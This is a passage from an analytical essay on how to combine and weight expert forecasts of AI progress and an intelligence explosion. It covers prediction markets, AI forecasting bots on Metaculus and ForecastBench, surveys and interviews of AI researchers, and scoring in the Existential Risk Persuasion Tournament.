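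In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) tested the statistical steps and compared polls of forecasters with prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, either alone or in teams, and they forecast 261 events over two years.

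The market beat the simple average of the polls in both years. When Atanasov and colleagues discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, the team polls beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a forecast well before the event. But the result reflects all three steps and the teamwork, so it does not show that weighting by past performance would have been enough on its own.

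A market also weights opinion by performance, so the comparison is not simply between weighted and unweighted opinion. Traders who have done well have more to spend and can move prices further than those who have lost most of their stake. This may explain part of the market's lead over the simple average.

Budescu and Chen (2015) tested weights more directly in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, using forecasts of almost 200 current events by 1,233 people. For every question, they calculated the crowd's score with and without each person. They weighted people who usually improved the score in proportion to the improvement, and gave no weight to those who usually made it worse. This beat both equal weighting and weights based on each person's own accuracy. A slightly less accurate forecaster with different information can add more to a group than an accurate one who repeats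 what everyone else already thinks. The same logic would apply to AI experts who all rely on the same few papers and benchmarks.

Weighting forecasts seems to help less once an organiser has selected good forecasters, as in Hanea and colleagues' test of Cooke's weights. By contrast, Tetlock and Gardner report that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15 to 30%, while the markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. These figures combine the effects of selecting people and of putting them in teams, but they suggest that choosing whom to include matters more than fine-tuning the weights afterwards. The ice-sheet panel showed the same pattern.

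### AI forecasters in 2026

Recent tournaments for AI systems also test whether selecting forecasters improves accuracy, with far more forecasters than most expert panels have. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs competitions in which bots use language models to research questions and submit probabilities. It compares the best bots with ten professional forecasters selected for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

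For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and h is the probability the human professionals gave it. Zero means a tie. A score of −0.26 means the ten bots typically gave the actual outcome 0.3% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did, a gap that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). With all 274 bots, the shortfall was about 11%.

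Metaculus very probably chose the summer's top ten bots on different questions from those it used for the comparison, so the test is out of sample. Had it used the same questions, their score would have been partly luck. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Metaculus's account of the previous season, describes the selection method that Metaculus has used since early 2025. It ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, then tested the top ten on 99 others that both groups had answered. Both sets of questions ran during the same months, and Metaculus knew who the top ten were only after the season. The result therefore shows that a good record on some questions carries over to others, but not that it lasts into the following year.

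In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus combined yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which ignores extreme answers, but weaker bots still lowered the large teams' scores.

This is good evidence against weighting everyone who enters equally. It is less relevant to a carefully chosen panel, because an open competition attracts many poor bots, whereas an organiser would not knowingly invite incompetent experts. Many bots also share underlying models and may make the same mistakes, so adding another bot helps less than adding a person with independent information.

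The best bots have improved quickly. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Individual professionals still have an edge, but only four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

AI forecasters have also reached statistical parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a computer generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). The difference was also not significant for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p =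 0.14 to 0.16).

The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems may be copying the market prices they can see, and notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. It also says that many supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from existing data.

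Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. He works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these systems, and he describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks the systems' main advantage is that they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

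### Short questions with familiar base rates

Thorough research of this kind works best when there are relevant facts to find. Most questions in the IARPA tournament took between a month and a year to resolve, and the spring Metaculus questions resolved within about five months. Most also had usable base rates. For example, a forecaster predicting whether a president will lose office by December can count how often presidents lose office in a typical year, then adjust for current events.

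Forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens. Tetlock and Gardner write that the accuracy of the political experts' forecasts declined towards chance about five years out. They know of no evidence that anyone can predict more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. An intelligence explosion could begin sooner than that, but forecasters have no base rate for it because nothing like it has happened before.

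Policymakers also need forecasts of what would happen if they acted, for instance by limiting the computing power available for AI research. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

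Extremising would be especially hard to justify for an intelligence explosion. The invented AI experts A, B and C put the probability of the threefold acceleration at 10%, 60% and 25%, and averaging these in log-odds with equal weights gives 28%. Extremising with a = 2 lowers the forecast to 13%. That would be reasonable if the three had largely separate evidence, but AI experts share much of theirs. The organiser could estimate a from shorter-term questions about AI, but would have to assume that the experts' evidence overlaps as much on an event that none of them has seen.

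## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

A forecasting tournament can identify accurate forecasters because its questions resolve within months. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about events decades away, so their organisers have had no accuracy scores to use as weights. Some people's views have still counted more than others', because the results depend on whom the organisers invited and who replied.

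### The 100 most cited authors and three other groups

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled the most prominent researchers as a separate group. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to the 100 living AI authors with the most citations on Microsoft Academic Search. They sent the same questions to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, who are published researchers, and to people who had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. One conference was about the philosophy and theory of AI, and the others were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

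Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years of HLMI and within 30 years, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, which they call superintelligence. The table gives each group's median answers.

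| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

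The two-year question comes closest to asking about an intelligence explosion. The most cited authors and the Greek researchers, who were not selected for fame, both thought such a fast step much less likely than the AGI attendees did. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that opinions depended more on people's research community than on how often they were cited. The AGI attendees had chosen to go to a conference about building general AI, and 46% of them thought that copying a human brain in software might contribute most to HLMI, compared with none of the most cited authors.

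The response rates changed the combined result. AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered, while the Greek researchers fell from 46% to 15%. Averaging the four groups' medians for superintelligence within 30 years gives 70% if each group is weighted by its number of replies and 62% if it is weighted by the number of people invited. Under the first method, the AGI attendees' weight is about twice their share of the invitations because they answered at a higher rate, not because anyone decided they deserved it.

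People who thought the subject misguided may also have not responded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and only three then did. Two of the three were from the most cited group and expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues, but two responses are far too few to rule out a bias. Müller and Bostrom write that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

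### Equal weights for 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger survey that avoided hand-picked groups. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, offered $50 for roughly 16 minutes' work, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

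A doctoral student with one paper counted as much as a Turing Award winner. People who had published nothing at the six venues that year had no weight, including any company researchers whose employers kept their work secret.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. To match the list of people invited, an organiser would need to give each industry respondent about one and a half times the average weight.

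That correction would probably not change the main forecast much, because most of these characteristics had no significant relationship with people's answers. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by citation count and found no significant difference in when they expected HLMI, nor did they find one by time in the field. Each comparison used only 200 or so people, so it could have missed a modest difference. These comparisons cover what cited researchers believe, while the workshops and economics experiments tested whether such researchers are more accurate. Still, weighting this survey by citations would have produced a similar date.

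Respondents' place of study made more difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and they were somewhat less likely to reply. A survey that recruited mainly through American universities would therefore have produced a later date from the same questions.

Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three estimates and averaging the curves with equal weights. This method averages the probabilities people assign to each year, as the Classical Model does. Averaging the years themselves would not have worked, since some respondents answered "never".

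### How the wording moved the date

The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Its definition of HLMI was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast date had barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), but it then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey added four venues, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave almost the same answers as those from the new ones.

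The way the question was asked affected the answers more than the year in which people answered it. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to give the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half to give the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions should measure the same belief, but the 50% point was 17 years away in answers to the first and 34 years away in answers to the second.

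The raw answers conflict. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent to the first version gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent to the second gave it 30%.

The gap was even larger when the survey asked about jobs instead of tasks. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much those jobs involve.

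Adamczewski merged the two questions and used medians instead of averages, which moved the 50% year to 2073. Adamczewski is unsure that the median is better, but the calculation shows that the same respondents' answers can yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on how an analyst handles them. Journalists have mostly reported the earliest year. A single year also hides how much respondents disagree, since the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

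In this survey, changing the wording of a question moved the forecast by decades, while sorting respondents by citations made no detectable difference. Weighting respondents by performance could not correct for this sensitivity to wording.

### What researchers said about an intelligence explosion

The 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one of them. The group's page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the full wording.

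The first version presented the argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this cycle "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. In the survey, 299 people rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

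| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

A newspaper would be accurate in reporting either that 53% of researchers gave the argument at least an even chance or that 71% gave it no better than an even chance. The word "could" in the argument also makes it easier to agree with, because someone may accept that a feedback loop could have this effect without expecting it to.

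The second version asked people to assume that HLMI would exist and to give the chance that it would cause the rate of technological improvement worldwide to "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within 30. The third version asked for the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the medians for the same periods were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Researchers' views on what would follow HLMI had changed far less since 2016 than their forecasts of when it would arrive. Four of the five medians across the three versions were the same as in 2016, and the other had risen from 50% to 60%.

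All three versions are conditional on AI having taken over nearly all research or every human task, so they cannot give the probability of an explosion by any particular date. The second and third also measure time from HLMI, which may be too late. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to do AI research, and it could begin before machines can wire a house or perform surgery.

Most respondents seem to have expected the opposite order. In the combined forecasts, the job of AI researcher became fully automatable after HLMI arrived, and later than the job of surgeon. When asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, more respondents named a job in computing or mathematics than in any other category.

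### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

The survey also covered forecasts for 39 specific tasks. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028, and coding agents can already do both. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that goes further by repeatedly changing its training code, training a model, and keeping or discarding the change.

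Respondents placed six tasks more than ten years away, including replicating a machine learning paper and writing one good enough for a leading conference. AI systems have since made fast progress on this work. Field reports that the company Sakana's "AI Scientist" has written papers that passed peer review at workshops, which have lower standards than the main conferences.

Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. The Decoder's *Survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* dates the novel to about 2030, which puts the mathematical problem at around 2050. Field writes that AI now solves problems that people in the field once thought needed genuinely new reasoning, such as those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so they are an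 easier test than the one in the survey.

These examples lean towards tasks that language models do well, and nobody appears to have scored all 39. Scoring them would be difficult because a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year by trying, so when no laboratory tries, someone has to guess. The general direction of the errors is still fairly clear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

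AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, mentions a fourth wave of the survey, run in 2024, with results "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog had not posted them by May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still uses the 2047 date. It also warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in it. Checks on who answered the email cannot detect this selection, because it happens when people choose a career.

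A different survey, reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The surveys differ, so these figures are only a loose guide to how far opinion has shifted.

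### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can show why people disagree, which a questionnaire with three numbers per question cannot. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories (defined here as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four more had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

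Nearly all the researchers accepted that AI could improve AI research, and 20 ranked automating that research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as teaching AI to tell a promising research idea from a mediocre one, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

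Some of the sceptics had worked at frontier laboratories. Field writes that 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism about the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement, which is whether the gains compound. Only 14 of the 25 had never worked at a frontier laboratory, so at least two of the sceptics must have. One current laboratory researcher, for example, expected the change to be gradual and disliked the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement to work.

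Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who took part were not a random sample. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. Field alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study is good evidence about the reasons researchers give but weak evidence about how many hold each view, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured a consensus.

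If someone did use such a sample to estimate a probability, the result would depend heavily on the mix of employers. Suppose laboratory researchers on average give an explosion a 60% chance and academics give it 20%. With 11 current or former laboratory researchers and nine academics, as in these interviews, weighting everyone equally gives 42%. With two from laboratories and 18 academics, it gives 24%. The estimates differ only because the organiser's choice of participants gave laboratories 55% of the total weight in the first sample and 10% in the second.

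An organiser who wants to avoid this can report the groups separately or decide in advance how much weight to give each. Both options require a view on why the groups disagree.

### Inside knowledge, or selection and interest

Laboratory researchers may be more confident because they have seen more. One told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched capabilities improve for years while outsiders' arguments that progress was about to stop kept proving wrong. Laboratory employees also said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement, whereas some academics had hardly considered it.

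Recent events partly support this explanation. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. After METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Insiders could already see the measurements that moved these informed outsiders, so some of the original disagreement probably came from unequal access to evidence.

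The other explanation is that the laboratories attract and reward believers. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to leave a university for a company trying to build it, and once there, they depend on investors. A startup founder in the study pointed out that laboratories have to raise enormous sums every year by showing growth, and sceptical participants thought this encouraged exaggeration.

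Academics have interests too. One said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher thought academics feared for their funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where anyone who does not criticise seems not to know enough. Correcting only for the laboratories' incentives would therefore wrongly treat academics as neutral.

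Both explanations are probably partly right, and former laboratory researchers could help to separate them. They have worked inside a company but no longer depend on it in the same way, although some may still own shares. The four in this study had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Interviewing people before and after they joined a laboratory would be more informative, because if selection is the explanation, they would already have been believers before they joined.

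An employee at an AI company can see that a new model saves colleagues weeks of work. But while humans still do much of the research, it is harder even for employees to observe whether each gain will make the next one easier. The case for trusting insiders is therefore weaker when they forecast an intelligence explosion than when they forecast next year's models.

A few participants also told Field and colleagues that researchers in China were widely sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey, the 600 or so respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the other respondents did. The two findings are compatible, since Asia is much larger than China and someone can expect HLMI soon without expecting an explosion. But a handful of interviews is a poor basis for giving a whole region's experts more or less weight.

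### No seed questions

None of these three studies scored participants on questions with known answers. Müller and Bostrom asked people to rate their own expertise from 0 to 9, and the average was 5.85. Grace and colleagues recorded citations, experience and how much thought people had given to the subject. Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change participants' minds. An analyst can use this information to weight people by reputation, confidence or employer, but not by how accurately they answer such questions.

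Performance weights calculated now from the 2023 survey would be badly biased, even though its anonymised data are public and AI has already mastered some of the 39 tasks. Respondents who estimated probabilities did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. All three forecasts resolve as "yes" once AI can do the task, but none can resolve as "no" before 2033. Scoring only the resolved forecasts would therefore give the best possible score to someone who had answered 100% to everything. This would give more weight to indiscriminate optimists and move the combined date for HLMI earlier for no good reason.

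Even in 2033, there would be too little data to weight individual respondents reliably, because each estimated dates for only four tasks, and Cooke originally advised using eight to ten seed questions for the Classical Model. About 300 people answered each version of the intelligence explosion question, so the analyst might still learn whether accurate respondents as a group gave different answers.

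A new survey could do better by including short-term questions from the start. The interviews offer some promising material for these, since 22 of the 25 interviewees discussed milestones or evidence that would change their views. Several mentioned METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete on its own, and one said that if the trend held, you could put the 40-hour mark "on a calendar". The Forecasting Research Institute is already moving in this direction with its continuing panel of experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its plan to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

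## Scored forecasts of AI progress and what they say about long-run beliefs

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, two studies scored people on short-term questions and also recorded their long-run beliefs. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about the risk of human extinction, and the AI Digest survey of 2025 asked when HLMI would arrive. These beliefs are close enough to forecasts of an intelligence explosion to test whether performance weighting would matter, though neither is such a forecast. Performance weights would change the combined forecast if accurate people hold different long-run beliefs from inaccurate ones, but would otherwise make little difference.

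### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams, then read other teams' forecasts and arguments, and they could revise their forecasts along the way. Participants could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), while the 2023 survey of AI researchers took about 16 minutes.

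The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100, taken from an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Group | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled, in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames.

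The same comments give reasons to doubt that the gap holds for experts and superforecasters in general. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% compared with 9%), and concern about AI is common in that movement. Recruiting experts differently might have produced a smaller gap.

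Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and gave the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, so the groups were far apart even under the same assumption about timing. Some teams had argued that AI might improve itself recursively and become very advanced very quickly, while others doubted that even advanced AI could overcome the practical difficulty of killing everyone. Scoring forecasts about next year's benchmarks would not show whether either argument is right.

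### How reciprocal scoring works

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for dates after 2030 the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this method a year earlier. An organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because an honest best estimate is also the best guess at what the other team will conclude.

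Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also win with little effort if everyone else makes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A thoughtless answer is 0, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. All three could settle on any of these numbers, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and they expect their own modelling to give the same result as hers, 500 million is the only answer all three can settle on.

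Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could soon be checked. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. Participants were randomly split into three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group's. When Karger and colleagues scored people's full ranges, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

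This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it works for the distant future, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict real outcomes that they would learn within four weeks. In the tournament, neither the forecasters nor the people whose forecasts they had to predict faced such a check on their forecasts for 2100.

### Why reciprocal scoring can reward shared error

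The argument for reciprocal scoring assumes that people's information is unbiased, so that their errors cancel out on average. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks everyone else is making the same mistake. Let T be the forecaster's own estimate, M the answer they expect from the other team, α the importance they attach to being right, and π the importance they attach to the prize. If both kinds of error hurt in proportion to their square, the forecaster chooses the answer *f* that minimises

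α(*f* − T)² + π(*f* − M)²,

which is *f* = (αT + πM)/(α + π).

In the invented panel, C gives a threefold acceleration in AI progress a 25% chance. If C expects the other team to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right, C should answer about 14%. If the other team is wrong, the organiser then sees a correction of only about 4 percentage points, instead of the 15 that C believes is needed.

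Karger and colleagues recognised this problem and replied that forecasters with strong records should not expect one another to be biased. That may be reasonable for elections or oil prices, but it is less convincing for AI, where people with excellent records in other fields have repeatedly underestimated progress.

The tournament avoided part of the problem by asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of other people's. C could say 25% and predict that the others would say 10%, with no reason to misstate either number. However, C's reciprocal score would measure only how well C knew other people's opinions, and two teams that share a false assumption can predict each other very well.

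Private information causes a similar difficulty. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But large teams do not help with secrets. An AI company employee who has seen unreleased results knows that outsiders have not, and would predict the outsiders' median forecast better by ignoring those results.

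The choice of score would have mattered a great deal in the tournament, because people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts, but 0.24% among the five who scored in the top fifth. Using only those five estimates would have cut the experts' forecast by more than 90%. Among the superforecasters, the median was 0.38% overall and 0.088% in the top fifth.

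Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' views. People who were especially worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, which lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

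Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures like reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and advise caution in using them as substitutes for real accuracy. Until researchers can compare reciprocal scores with long-run outcomes, weighting experts by these scores seems closer to weighting them by reputation than by performance, since reciprocal scores and reputations both depend on other people's opinions.

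### The 2025 scoring of 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

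Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
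| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One way to judge the strength of this evidence is to weight each group by the probability it gave to the results, as in Cooke's coin example. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four outcomes. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. That would still justify giving the experts more weight on AI progress, but it would hardly justify ignoring the superforecasters.

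The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while the median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the technology that did. An overall accuracy score would hide this pattern because it treats overestimates and underestimates the same.

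Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it did not beat a simple formula that extended each trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited both of these methods.

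The institute then compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Taken at face value, this means that weighting people by their accuracy on the 38 questions would have had no consistent effect on the forecasts for 2100.

### Could 38 questions have revealed a relationship?

Accuracy over a few dozen questions depends heavily on luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which the true probability of every event was known. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three-quarters of the time. On the same assumptions, the better forecaster would win about two-thirds of the time over 38 questions and about 55% of the time over four.

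Luck matters even more when many people compete. In one simulation with 300 contestants, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, because the best forecasters gave nearly the same answers while some of the others made errors that happened to improve their scores. Aldous warns that the model unrealistically treats people's errors as independent, when forecasters who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. The tournaments that identified superforecasters also had many more questions, spread over several years.

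As in Burgman's workshops, noise in the accuracy scores makes any real relationship look weaker. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. If luck accounts for 60% of the variation in scores on the 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.13, which would probably not be significant. If an analyst used only the four AI outcomes and luck accounted for 90% of the variation, even a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.13.

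The study's results therefore rule out a strong link between risk beliefs and general forecasting skill, but not a moderate link between risk beliefs and skill at forecasting AI. The experts forecast AI progress more accurately and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, which hints at such a link. But this is weak evidence, because the two groups differed in many other ways, including how the institute recruited them.

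More questions of the same kind might not have helped. The tournament's report, as quoted in the comments on the institute's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Scores on seed questions can favour one side of a dispute only if the two sides answer differently, so an organiser should pilot candidate questions with both sides and keep those on which they disagree.

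The next large set of answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute will also be able to test by 2030 whether people who forecast well over two or three years do so over eight, but that will be too late for anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

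### The AI Digest survey of 2025

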